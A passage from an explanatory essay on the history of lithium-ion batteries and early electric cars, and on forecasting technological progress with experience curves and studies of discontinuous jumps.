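Lithium cobalt oxide also made it possible to assemble a cell in its discharged state, with all the lithium in the cathode and none in the anode. No battery company in Europe or the United States wanted to license the patent. Goodenough writes that they "could not imagine starting with a discharged battery". Whittingham had already pointed out that a cell could start with lithium in its titanium disulphide. Lithium cobalt oxide offered enough voltage to make this approach worthwhile, but the Oxford group had no suitable anode.

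### An anode without lithium metal

Graphite was the obvious candidate. It consists of layers of carbon, takes in one lithium ion for every six carbon atoms and works at nearly the same voltage as lithium metal. Chemists had known since the mid-1970s that lithium could enter it. But in propylene carbonate, the solvent that battery developers preferred, solvent molecules entered along with the lithium and split the layers apart. In the early 1980s Rachid Yazami and Philippe Touzain in France avoided this damage by using a solid electrolyte.

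Yoshino, at the Japanese chemical company Asahi Kasei, began working with polyacetylene, a plastic that conducts electricity, in 1981. *Brief History and Future of the Lithium-Ion Battery* (Yoshino, 2019) explains that researchers usually tested each electrode separately before combining them. His anode kept improving in these tests. When he wanted to try it in a battery, he found that none of the 15 main cathode materials contained lithium, because their developers had designed them for lithium metal anodes. His anode had no lithium either, so the battery would have had no lithium ions to move between the electrodes.

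On the last working day of 1982, Yoshino was clearing his office and came across Goodenough's 1980 paper. It described a cathode full of lithium for which Goodenough and his colleagues had found no suitable anode. Early in 1983, more than two years after the cathode was published, Yoshino's team put the two electrodes together in a test tube, and the battery worked.

Polyacetylene's flaws became clear once the cell was complete. It deteriorated when hot, and its density was so low that the battery would have been light but almost as bulky as a lead–acid one. Carbon is denser, and in 1984 Yoshino's team tested carbons from various manufacturers, but none worked. Another division of Asahi Kasei happened to be growing carbon fibres from hot vapour, and these had the right degree of crystal order to take in and release lithium. Yoshino filed a patent on the carbon and cobalt oxide cell in 1985.

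The team later turned to petroleum coke, which contains both ordered and disordered carbon. According to the Academy, the disordered regions probably kept the solvent from splitting the ordered ones apart. Coke works at about 0.5 volts above lithium metal, which lowers the cell's voltage by that amount.

The table shows the estimated energy each pair of electrodes could store, ignoring the weight of the rest of the cell. The estimates assume 2.2 volts for titanium disulphide against lithium, 4 volts for cobalt oxide with half its lithium in use, and one lithium ion per 12 carbon atoms in coke.

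| Anode | Cathode | Voltage | Energy of the electrode materials (Wh/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium metal | Titanium disulphide | 2.2 | 500 |
| Lithium metal | Cobalt oxide | 4.0 | 550 |
| Coke | Titanium disulphide | 1.7 | 175 |
| Coke | Cobalt oxide | 3.5 | 275 |
| Graphite | Cobalt oxide | 3.9 | 390 |

Changing the cathode from titanium disulphide to cobalt oxide adds only 10% to the energy if the anode is lithium metal, but nearly 60% if it is coke. These gains depend on the voltage assumed for titanium disulphide. At 2.5 volts, the highest figure in the Nobel sources, there is no gain with lithium metal but still a gain of about a third with coke. Researchers who tested both cathodes against lithium metal, as was usual, would therefore have underestimated the benefit of cobalt oxide in a safe battery.

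The estimate also supports Goodenough's worry about sulphides. Sony's first product stored about 80 Wh/kg, or 29% of the figure for its electrode materials. At the same percentage, a battery using coke and titanium disulphide would store about 50 Wh/kg, which a nickel–cadmium battery could match.

Yoshino next had to find out whether the cell was safe. No standard tests existed for this kind of battery, so his team chose more than ten and ran them at a site where Asahi Kasei tested explosives. They dropped a steel weight on the new cell, and an hour later it still showed no sign of danger. In 1986, a lithium metal battery began to burn intensely 20 seconds after the same test. That battery was non-rechargeable, so the comparison isn't exact, but it separates the hazard of the metal from the hazard of dendrites.

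### The 1989 recall

Lithium metal was still further ahead commercially. Moli Energy, a Canadian company, was selling a rechargeable battery with a lithium metal anode and a molybdenum disulphide cathode. The battery gave 2.2 volts and powered an NTT mobile phone, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Sony' Camcorder Equipped with the 'Dream Battery'*. On 10 August 1989, one of these phones caught fire in Japan and slightly burned its user. Moli's early findings pointed to a short circuit caused by damage during manufacturing, according to Electric Autonomy's *New lessons from the epic story of Moli Energy* (2020). The recall covered 10,000 phones.

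A fault this rare is hard to find in a laboratory. If one cell in 10,000 catches fire, a test of 500 cells has a 95% chance of producing no fires. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a laboratory would have to test about 30,000 cells without a fire. The cells would also need months of use, because dendrites grow over many charges.

Crabtree and colleagues count four rechargeable lithium metal batteries that reached the market and failed. The last had an internal safety system, but it needed several hours to charge, and few people bought it. After Moli's recall, many researchers accepted the heavier carbon anode in exchange for safety.

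### From a laboratory cell to Sony's product

Asahi Kasei had a working cell but had never made rechargeable batteries, and it lacked the equipment to coat and wind the electrodes. It needed this equipment because organic electrolytes carry ions much more slowly than water-based ones, so the electrodes have to be thin and have a large area to deliver a useful current. Manufacturers mix the electrode powder with a binder, spread the paste evenly on metal foil, and roll up the two foils with a separator between them.

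Sony had similar experience from making magnetic tape, which is plastic film with a thin coating of metal oxide particles in a binder. It also knew how to make oxide particles of a uniform size. Part of the missing input was therefore a manufacturing skill developed outside the battery industry.

Sources differ on how much Sony took from Asahi Kasei. Goodenough writes that Sony licensed Yoshino's cell, and *A brief history of Li-ion batteries*, an unsigned timeline, says Asahi Kasei showed Sony the technology in 1987. Flavell-While's *Yoshio Nishi*, a profile of the engineer who led Sony's project, describes Nishi's team reaching the same design by elimination. A carbon anode contains no lithium at first, and no practical amount of electrolyte could hold enough, so the lithium had to come from the cathode.

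Mass-producing the battery exposed more faults. The usual way of preparing cobalt oxide gave a fine powder, which could react all at once and start a fire if the cell was crushed. Nishi's team made coarser particles by starting from granules and adding extra lithium carbonate. They also added vents, a separator whose pores closed when it overheated, and a link that disconnected the cathode if the pressure rose.

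Another fault appeared with hard carbon, a more disordered material that Sony used in its second-generation battery. In the laboratory the team had heated the carbon before grinding it to powder, but for the factory they ground it first because it was easier to grind before heating. The powder barely stuck to the binder, which the team discovered on the day of the production line's opening ceremony. Nishi skipped the ceremony to work on the problem, and the team eventually solved it with a better binder.

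The battery that Sony launched in 1991 had a coke anode and a cobalt oxide cathode. It stored about 80 Wh per kilogram and 200 Wh per litre. A joint venture between Asahi Kasei and Toshiba followed in 1992.

### Why camcorders came first

Sony wanted a lighter, longer-running battery for its Handycam video cameras. Nishi, who ran the project, says Sony first had audio and video equipment in mind, though Goodenough remembers the aim as a wireless telephone. But Sony's sales staff objected to the project, and many battery companies thought nickel–metal hydride would be the next generation.

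Camcorder buyers would pay extra for a lighter device, and the battery was so small that its price per watt-hour mattered little. At, say, $5 per watt-hour, a 10 Wh camcorder battery would cost $50 and a 24,000 Wh car battery would cost $120,000. Lithium-ion cell prices later fell by about 97%. Small devices are also easier to make safe. If each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of catching fire, the risk is two in a million for a camera with two cells and about 0.7% for a car with 7,000.

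Laptops and phones came next. An unrelated improvement in chips made the battery more valuable for phones. Yoshino explains that the chips in early mobile phones needed 5.5 volts, which took five nickel–metal hydride cells or two lithium-ion cells. Chips in digital phones needed only 3 volts, so one lithium-ion cell could replace three nickel–metal hydride cells, and phone makers soon switched completely.

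### A layer that protects graphite

Sony had started selling its battery without solving the graphite problem. A different solvent, ethylene carbonate, solved it. On the first charge, some of this solvent breaks down on the graphite and leaves a thin film called the solid electrolyte interphase. Lithium ions can pass through the film, but electrons and solvent molecules cannot, so the reaction stops and the graphite stays intact. With propylene carbonate, the film keeps dissolving, growing and cracking.

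Researchers had mostly ignored ethylene carbonate because it is solid at room temperature. Nishi's team considered it and concluded that no added solvent would lower its melting point enough. But mixing it with thinner solvents did make a usable liquid, and Jeff Dahn's group at Moli Energy reported in 1990 that graphite worked in such a mixture. The group had submitted the paper two months after the phone fire.

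Sony's batteries improved from 80 Wh/kg with coke to 120 with hard carbon and 155 with graphite. Graphite also kept the voltage steadier as the battery drained, which suited phones that stopped working below 3 volts. Crabtree and colleagues consider the protective film a lucky discovery. Reactions between an electrode and the electrolyte usually damage a battery, and nobody had planned for a protective one.

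### Build the whole cell early

A cell with an anode, cathode, electrolyte, separator, binder and metal foils has 15 pairs of components that might not work together. Testing each component alone doesn't show whether the pairs are compatible. Graphite anodes failed because of the electrolyte's solvent, polyacetylene had no cathode to supply its lithium, and Sony's hard carbon would not stick to the binder. The battery scientist George Blomgren has suggested that Dahn's group fell behind Yoshino's for a similar reason. Dahn's group tested carbon against lithium metal instead of an oxide cathode, so they didn't see that their electrolyte corroded the aluminium foil a complete battery would need.

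Some of these conflicts are visible on paper. In 1981 Yoshino could have written out the reaction for a complete cell and asked where the lithium would come from. He did write out the reaction as soon as he read Goodenough's paper. Only an experiment could have revealed the problems with the solvent and the binder. Even a crude complete cell is useful for finding such problems, as the test-tube battery of 1983 was.

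Researchers still need to test components separately, because a battery's failure alone doesn't reveal which part caused it, and they might reject a good component that was paired with a bad one. But a component's success in a separate test should raise confidence in the whole technology only a little until someone has tested the components together.

Most researchers had been waiting for a safe lithium metal anode for everyday rechargeable batteries, which was still missing when Crabtree and colleagues wrote their history in 2015. Graphite, the material that succeeded, holds only a tenth as much charge per gram. But the cathode accounts for most of the weight of the electrodes, so by the estimate above, using graphite instead of lithium metal reduces the energy by only about 30%. A target for the anode alone would have ruled out graphite, but a target for the whole battery, such as twice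 the energy of nickel–cadmium and no fires, would not have.

Hidden faults also make the expected wait longer than it looks. If each repair takes three years and has a one-in-three chance of being the last one needed, the expected wait is nine years, even though at every stage the only known problem looks three years from a solution.

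## Compare with the rival technology: the electric car

Sony's lithium-ion battery only had to beat other batteries. Making a good enough battery for an electric car is harder, because drivers compare the whole car with a petrol car, and engineers have been improving petrol cars since the 1890s. How good the battery has to be therefore depends partly on how much petrol cars improve.

### How common electric cars were

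The US Census Bureau first counted car production in 1900. Rhodes reports in *Car Wars* (2014) that 109 manufacturers had built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 cars with internal combustion engines. Electric cars were 38% of the 4,192 cars built.

Some sources give 28%, including a PBS timeline reprinted in the blog post *Electric Car Dreams* (2010). That doesn't match the census counts, since 28% of 4,192 is only about 1,170 cars. It may be a slip for 38%. Skift's *Why there were more electric cars on the road in 1900* (2012) gives 34%, and Curbed's *A brief history of electric cars* (2017) gives a third of all vehicles on the road. The census can't confirm either figure because it counted cars made, not cars in use.

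CleanTechnica's *38% Of American Cars Were Electric In 1900* (2018) gives the right percentage but the wrong number of electric cars: 33,842, which is eight times the census count of cars of all kinds. According to EnergyBC's *Early electric automobiles*, 33,842 was the number of electric cars registered in the United States in 1912.

The later rows of the table come from the Census Bureau's *Automobiles* (1922), except for the 1904 number of electric cars, which comes from *Automobile Industry*, a newspaper report of the census.

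| Census | Cars made | Electric cars | Electric share | Petrol share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 4,192 | 1,575 | 38% | 22% |
| 1904 | Over 21,000 | 1,425 | 7% | About 86% |
| 1909 | About 126,600 | 3,826 | 3% | 95.1% |
| 1914 | About 569,000 | – | Under 1% | 99.1% |
| 1919 | About 1.68 million | – | Under 0.3% | 99.8% |

Electric car makers lost most of their market share between 1900 and 1904. Their output fell by about 10% in those years, while petrol car makers' output rose about 20-fold. By 1909 electric output had recovered to more than twice its 1900 level, but petrol output had grown almost 130-fold since 1900. Electric output fell again between 1914 and 1919, by 32%.

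### How the cars compared

Steam cars sold best at first. Locomobile alone built 1,600 in 1900, according to *Why Internal Combustion?* in Invention & Technology. But the driver had to wait for the water to boil before setting off. Petrol cars were noisy and smelly, and the driver had to start the engine with a hand crank that could kick back hard enough to break a jaw. An electric car started at once and ran quietly. It was also more reliable than either rival, according to IEEE's *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* (2025).

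The electric car's weakness was range. Rhodes gives 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads, followed by many hours of charging. An 1899 text reprinted in Click Americana's *Cars from the 1900s* gives a shorter charging time of about three hours. Later cars went further. A Detroit Electric in the collection of The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, was in use from 1922 and had a range of 70 to 100 miles, but its top speed was only about 25 miles an hour. Electric cars could go much faster, and one set a world speed record of 39 miles an hour in 1898, but such speeds drained the battery too quickly for ordinary driving.

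Petrol cars were faster and could go much further. Shops across the country already sold petrol, a cheap by-product of making lamp oil, and filling a tank took minutes. In 1900 these advantages mattered little in a city full of horses, and roads outside the cities were terrible. But cars were mostly rich men's toys, and Rhodes writes that these men cared far more about touring the countryside than about short trips in town. Electric cars quickly fell behind. AutoTrader.ca's *A Brief History of Early Electric Cars* (2019) counts 58 steam cars, 58 petrol cars and only 23 electric ones at a New York motor show in 1902.

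### What the battery could and could not do

A small calculation shows why touring was so hard for an electric car. Suppose a car weighs *M* kilograms without its battery or fuel, which weighs *m* kilograms and delivers *e* watt-hours per kilogram to the wheels. If moving each kilogram of the loaded car one mile takes *k* watt-hours, the range in miles is

*R* = *e* × *m* / (*k* × (*M* + *m*))

The table assumes a light, slow car with *M* = 800 and *k* = 0.125. The efficiencies are rough values for an early petrol engine, an early electric drive and a modern electric drive. The lithium-ion figure is for a battery pack, including its casing.

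| Energy source | Stored (Wh/kg) | Share reaching the wheels | Delivered (Wh/kg) | Weight needed for 70 miles | Weight needed for 200 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 12,000 | 10% | 1,200 | 6 kg | 17 kg |
| Lead–acid battery | 35 | 75% | 26 | 400 kg | 16,000 kg |
| Lithium-ion battery | 160 | 85% | 136 | 55 kg | 180 kg |

Petrol stores about 340 times as much energy per kilogram as a lead–acid battery. The petrol engine wastes most of it, which cuts the advantage at the wheels to about 46 times. That advantage is still decisive on long trips, because an electric car uses energy to move its own battery. As the battery's mass *m* grows, the range approaches a ceiling of *e*/*k*, which is 210 miles for lead–acid. A range of 200 miles is so close to that ceiling that it requires the absurd 16-tonne battery in the table. At 70 miles the lead–acid car is heavy but practical, and people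 did buy cars with about that range.

The historian David Kirsch, of the University of Maryland, told Rhodes that leading engineers in 1900 would have said they were only waiting for a breakthrough in batteries. In 1901 Thomas Edison announced that he was close to one. His cell used nickel and iron electrodes in an alkaline solution. After a false start in 1903, it reached the market properly in 1909. It lasted longer than lead–acid and stored somewhat more energy for its weight, but it cost more, worked poorly in the cold and did not make touring practical. By the calculation above, even a battery that stored 50% more energy for its weight than lead–acid would have to weigh about 1,400 kilograms to take the car 200 miles.

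Kirsch argues that Edison's promise of a far better battery soon also hurt electric car sales. It gave buyers a reason to put off buying an electric car, and many who did so bought a petrol car or no car at all. This is plausible, but showing how many sales were lost would require evidence about individual buyers.

### Cheap petrol cars and the electric starter

Petrol cars dominated production before Ford's Model T or the electric starter went on sale, so neither was the original cause of the electric car's decline, although popular accounts often blame them. Petrol cars made up about 86% of production in 1904, four years before Ford launched the Model T at about $850, and 95% in 1909, three years before Cadillac began selling cars with Charles Kettering's starter.

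Price may have mattered earlier. Olds Motor Works built more than 5,000 low-priced petrol cars in 1904, more than the whole industry's output of electric and steam cars. By 1912, according to Curbed, a petrol car cost $650 and an electric roadster about $1,750. Improvements to the petrol car made a recovery by the electric car much less likely.

The starter was an electric motor with a battery. IEEE calls the result the "electrified gasoline" car, and Mom (1997), a historian of technology, argues that today's car is electrified both technically and culturally. Petrol car makers had copied the electric car's greatest convenience with a small battery that the engine recharged, but electric car makers had no similar way to copy the petrol car's range.

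### Electricity outside the cities

A third explanation is that drivers had too few places to charge. Taalbi and Nielsen tested this in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (Nature Energy, 2021), using data on more than 36,000 American passenger car models from 1895 to 1942. Their statistical model relates manufacturers' choice of power source to the cars' price and performance and to the infrastructure around them, with some data for individual municipalities. They write in Scientific American that electric cars cost more, but not relative to their performance, and that their average range in the 1910s was about 90 miles. The model's results suggest that slow electrification was the main reason manufacturers chose petrol.

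Taalbi and Nielsen estimated that electric cars might have reached 68–79% of the market if the electricity grid had spread 20 years earlier, according to Bakker's summary in *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (2021).

Modern data support the mechanism. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) examines 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017. Part of the analysis compares municipalities that got their first charging stations with a weighted mix of similar ones that had none. The results suggest that early stations encouraged people to buy electric cars.

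The 68–79% estimate is much less certain than the finding that infrastructure mattered. It assumes conditions very different from any in the data, under which petrol car makers might have cut prices or fitted starters sooner. The data also describe the models on offer, so they are better evidence of what manufacturers chose to build than of what drivers wanted. Charging stations could not have made touring easy. With a range of 60 miles and a three-hour charge, a 200-mile trip needs three stops and about seven hours of charging. Exchanging the battery would avoid the wait, but EnergyBC notes that exchange schemes failed to catch on.

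The events of 1910 to 1914 also fit this explanation poorly. Few homes had electricity before 1910, even in cities. EnergyBC reports that charging had become much easier by 1912, when about 20 companies were making electric cars. Yet petrol's share rose from 95% to 99% between 1909 and 1914. Either charging was not the main problem, or the petrol car's lead was already too large to reverse.

### Kirsch's case and the reply

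Kirsch thinks business decisions and institutions mattered more than the battery. The Electric Vehicle Company (EVC), an early leader, planned to run 12,000 electric taxis in American cities instead of selling cars to individuals. It built about 2,000, which were clumsy and expensive to run. Their batteries weighed a ton and had to be removed after every trip. EVC defaulted in 1907, and Kirsch argues that people unfairly blamed electric propulsion for the failure of a business model. According to India Environment Portal's *Distant dream*, a review of Kirsch's book, the industry did not start organising support for electric vehicles until 1909, which Kirsch considers too late.

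Economists have a general theory of how an early accident could have lasting effects. Each petrol car sold made it more profitable to open filling stations and search for oil, which made the next petrol car more attractive. Brian Arthur argued in 1989 that small events can lock a market into an inferior technology in this way. The economist Richard Nelson thought that with different luck, people might now drive steam or electric cars. *The Electric Truck in America* (1998) also favors mainly non-technical explanations over battery weight.

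Other historians and economists disagree. James Flink held that the petrol engine was inherently better for cars. The economist Stephen Margolis argues that if another technology served drivers better, entrepreneurs would profit by organising the switch. In a 2019 history, Kerry Segrave blames the electric car's failure on high prices and persistent battery trouble, according to the publisher's summary on T2M.

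EVC's mistakes cannot be the whole explanation, because petrol cars also won in Europe, where other companies made the decisions. Electric vehicles also survived where range hardly mattered. Electric delivery trucks lasted into the 1920s, and electric power came to dominate in forklifts and golf carts. We would expect this if the battery was good enough for short trips but too heavy for long ones. Kirsch's argument is stronger for city cars and taxis, which could have kept a larger share of the market under better management.

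### The return of the electric car

Air pollution and the oil crisis of the 1970s revived interest in electric cars. Congress passed a law in 1976 to fund research on electric and hybrid vehicles, but drivers still bought petrol cars. In 1990 California required 2% of new cars to produce no exhaust emissions by 1998 and 10% by 2003, according to CosmoLearning's *Who Killed the Electric Car?*. A petrol engine cannot reach zero emissions however much it improves, so petrol cars could not compete for that share of new cars.

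According to POV's *Gasoline 1, Electric 0*, General Motors (GM) reportedly spent a billion dollars developing the EV1, which it introduced in late 1996. The first version had lead–acid batteries and could keep up with motorway traffic, but its range was similar to that of the 1922 Detroit Electric. Buyers were used to petrol cars that went several hundred miles on a tank. GM built just over 1,000 EV1s and ended the programme in 2002, citing low demand, then recalled and crushed nearly all of them. Technology and Society, reviewing a 2022 book by the historian Matthew Eisler, adds that the promise of hydrogen cars and the success of early hybrids helped weaken California's mandate.

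Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning founded Tesla in 2003 to build a fast, expensive electric car. The Roadster, which went on sale in 2008, used thousands of small lithium-ion cells of the kind made for laptops and could travel more than 200 miles on a charge. Sales of consumer electronics had funded much of the battery's development, and wealthy drivers then paid for the next step. Cheaper cells later made electric cars affordable for more buyers.

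The International Energy Agency counted more than 17 million electric cars sold worldwide in 2024, including plug-in hybrids. That was over a fifth of all new cars sold, and the agency expected the share to exceed a quarter in 2025. The 2024 share was nearly half in China but about a tenth in the United States. Manufacturers in both countries could buy lithium-ion batteries, so prices, policy and the cars on offer must explain much of the gap. This is consistent with *What’s Driving the Electric Car Revival?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, where Eisler disputes that electric cars simply had to wait for better batteries. Still, it is hard to see how electric cars could have reached a fifth of the market with lead–acid batteries.

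### Complements, and the old technology's room to improve

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) compare rival technologies by distinguishing each product's performance as developed, which depends on its components and design, from its performance as used, which also depends on what the user has to add. They use "complement" only for these additions, such as charging stations.

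In a race staged by Car and Driver, a 2013 Tesla Model S beat a 1915 Model T from Detroit to New York by only about an hour, and only because the Model T broke down on the way and had to avoid expressways. Tesla owners pointed out that their car would win easily once fast chargers lined the route.

In Adner and Kapoor's framework, the speed of a transition depends on whether the new technology still lacks complements and how much room the old technology has to improve. They tested this on ten generations of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto silicon chips, sold between 1972 and 2009. Each new generation could print finer detail than the old one when it went on sale, which its customers wanted, yet some took over in a few years and others never did.

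The main complements in lithography are the mask, which carries the pattern, and the resist, the light-sensitive coating on the silicon. Adner and Kapoor counted trade journal articles about problems with each generation's masks and resists, and classed a generation as lacking complements if it had more than the average of 4.6 articles. They also measured how much the old machines improved after the new ones arrived. The waits below run from the first sale of the new generation to the year it outsold the old one.

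| | Old technology had little room to improve | Old technology had much room to improve |
|---|---|---|
| **New technology had its complements** | Four cases, 3 years on average | One case, 7 years |
| **New technology lacked complements** | Two cases, neither took over | Three cases, more than 11 years on average |

In one of the slow cases, the old technology improved, so the new one had more to beat. A generation of lithography machines that used 248-nanometre light needed a new kind of resist, which took years to develop. Meanwhile, better masks cut the smallest feature that the older machines could print from 500 nanometres to 350. The new machines took 11 years to win the market.

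In the two cases at the lower left, a third technology that already had its complements overtook both newcomers. Adner and Kapoor had predicted a long delay and then a rapid takeover by the newcomers once their complements arrived. Ten cases from one industry are a small sample, and one cell of the table contains a single transition. The measure of the old technology's room to improve is also available only afterwards, although the industry experts they interviewed agreed on what was limiting each generation.

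The electric car of 1900 belongs at the lower right of the table. It lacked charging stations, and petrol cars could still gain from mass production, better roads and the electric starter. An engineer setting a target for the battery in 1900 would have based it on competing with a noisy, unreliable petrol car that was hard to start. By 1912, an electric car with that battery would have had to compete with a cheaper petrol car that started at the push of a button.

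### Setting a target that moves

Anyone setting a target figure should therefore estimate how good the rival will be when the component arrives. That estimate can be too high or too low. In 2014 Bill Reinert, who had managed Toyota's advanced technology group in the United States, told an interviewer that "the bar gets raised all the time" and predicted that the market for electric cars would stay small. He was right that petrol cars and hybrids were still improving, but electric cars improved faster.

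If a component has to become *G* times better to match its rival, improves by a fraction *r* a year and faces a rival that improves by a fraction *g*, the wait in years is

*T* = ln *G* / ln((1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*))

Suppose a battery has to become four times better to match the petrol car, and improves by 5% a year. If the petrol car does not improve, the battery catches up in about 28 years. If the petrol car improves by 3% a year on the same measure, catching up takes about 72 years, and at 5% the battery never catches up.

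## Decide between a missing component and gradual improvement

The formula for how long a battery needs to catch up with a petrol car assumes that the battery improves by the same percentage every year. Blue LEDs instead stayed too dim for most uses for two decades, then became bright within about two years. Dormant technologies that improve steadily need a different kind of forecast from those that become usable suddenly.

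In the missing-component model, a technology stays nearly useless until one component arrives. Until then, almost nobody buys it, improving its other components achieves little, and its past progress is a poor guide to when the missing component will arrive. In the gradual model, the technology works all along and steadily gets cheaper or better. Adoption looks sudden because many buyers switch from a rival at a similar price or level of performance. If this model is right, price or performance should show a measurable trend for years before wide adoption, while sales grow among buyers with unusual needs.

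Suppose a product costs $1,000 and gets 13% cheaper every year. A tenth of buyers will have switched to it by the time it costs $170, and nine-tenths by the time it costs $60. The first tenth takes almost 13 years to switch, but the share reaches nine-tenths only seven and a half years later, even though the price falls at the same rate throughout. Someone who saw only the sales figures might wrongly conclude that there was a breakthrough in year 13.

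### Wright's law and the price of batteries

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who was studying the cost of aeroplanes, proposed that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far:

cost = *a* × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *x* is cumulative production, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of *x* cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*), called the learning rate. A *b* of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. A graph of this relationship is called an experience curve.

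Lithium-ion batteries are a well-documented example of gradual improvement. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) combines the most reliable of 25 series of cell prices. The inflation-adjusted price per kilowatt-hour fell by about 97% after the 1991 launch. Between 1992 and 2016 it fell by an average of 13% a year, or 20% for each doubling of the number of cells made.

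If battery prices fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a 97% fall takes about 16 doublings (0.8^15.7 ≈ 0.03), or roughly a 50,000-fold increase in cumulative production. The annual market, measured in energy capacity, has grown by roughly the same factor since 1992, but this doesn't independently confirm the 20% rate, because Ziegler and Trancik fitted it to much the same history. Each doubling tends to take longer as production grows. Another 97% fall at the same rate would require about 50,000 times as many batteries as manufacturers have made so far.

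Small differences in the learning rate have large effects on forecasts. Earlier studies of lithium-ion cells had found rates from 14% to 30%. At 30%, a 97% fall in price would require a 900-fold increase in production, and at 14% it would require a 10 million-fold increase. When Ziegler and Trancik extended the price trends from those studies, cells reached $75 per kilowatt-hour in 2009 on one series and in 2027 on another. Even their own combined series gave a wide range of learning rates, depending on which years they used.

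BloombergNEF, a research company, surveys the price of complete battery packs, which cost more than bare cells. In its latest survey, the average price rose 5% in 2026, from $111 to $117 per kilowatt-hour, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). It was still 92% below the 2010 price after inflation, an average fall of about 15% a year. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports that this was only the second annual rise since 2010. The price of electric vehicle packs rose 2%, to $104, while the price of racks for stationary storage rose 23%, to $89.

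A year earlier, BloombergNEF had forecast a 3% fall in battery prices for 2026, as EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reported. Strong demand for storage, American tariffs and Chinese tax changes pushed prices up instead. BloombergNEF's Evelina Stoikou argues that such shocks rarely change the trend over five to ten years, according to IT之家's *BNEF：2026年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟* (2026). The 2022 increase supports her view because it did not last, but it is too soon to tell whether this one will.

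### What made batteries cheaper

An experience curve relates cost to production but doesn't show what lowered the cost. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) gives an equation for the cost of a standard cylindrical cell, whose terms include the charge its cathode holds, the thickness of its foils, the price of its materials and the size of the factory. Using values for cells made in 1995–2000 and in 2010–2015, the paper estimates how much the change in each term contributed to the fall in cost from about $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour.

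Packing more charge into each cell accounted for 38% of the fall. Capacity rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours in a cell of the same size, which spread the cost of the can, the factory and much else over more energy. Cheaper cathode materials accounted for another 18%, partly because manufacturers replaced some of the cobalt with nickel, manganese and aluminium. Costs other than materials contributed about 14%, but the data are poor, and the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 26%.

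Ziegler and colleagues also divided the same fall by type of effort. They attributed 54% to research and development, nearly 30% to economies of scale and only 2% to learning by doing, which they defined narrowly as improvements from routine commercial production. The remaining 14% had other or mixed causes. Batteries followed Wright's law closely with very little of this learning, though people often take the law to mean that factories improve with practice. Sales may have mattered more by giving companies a reason to pay for research. According to MIT News, much of the research spending came after batteries were on the market.

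### How well cost curves forecast

Researchers usually test a forecasting rule by hindcasting, which means fitting the rule to the data available in a past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used this method to compare six formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Wright's law forecast best, but a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year whatever the level of production, was close behind.

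The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows by 54% a year and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by 13% a year, so both laws fit equally well. Their forecasts would differ if production stopped growing, but few technologies in the data provide that test. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and found that the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

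Errors grow with the length of the forecast. In tests by Nagy and colleagues, the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained why errors grow. They began with 66 technologies, kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only the last five yearly changes in cost. In their model, cost follows a steady trend plus a random shock each year, and the shocks have lasting effects. If a forecaster looks *τ* years ahead using *m* past changes, the average squared error is proportional to

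*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The *τ* term comes from the accumulating shocks, and *τ*²/*m* from misjudging the trend. When the trend is estimated from five past changes, the typical error at ten years is five times the error at one year. The real errors were larger than independent shocks would produce, so Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. This version matched the real errors well.

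They then applied it to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Their figures imply a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with roughly a two-thirds chance of a price between $0.05 and $0.42. They estimated about a 5% chance that the price would not fall.

For forecasting when a wait will end, the error in the date matters more than the error in the price. If a price falls by 13% a year, a price forecast that is wrong by a factor of two will be about five years too early or too late in predicting when the price reaches a threshold. That is accurate enough to be useful, provided the forecaster knows the threshold.

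These tests cover technologies that were already in production. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of production data, and Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. The results show that an established decline in cost usually continues, but not that one will start for a technology nobody can yet make.

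### How common jumps are

The missing-component model predicts jumps in progress. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for such jumps. It was run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, which measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend the progress came. If a technology at 600 units has been improving by 2 units a year and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

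AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. Twenty trends had at least one jump worth more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one worth more than a century. Many of these trends were too irregular to extrapolate. Only 12 trends had a clear jump of more than a century, and ten events caused all of these jumps. The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to jump, so these shares are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Large, clear jumps made up about 14% of total progress in the average trend.

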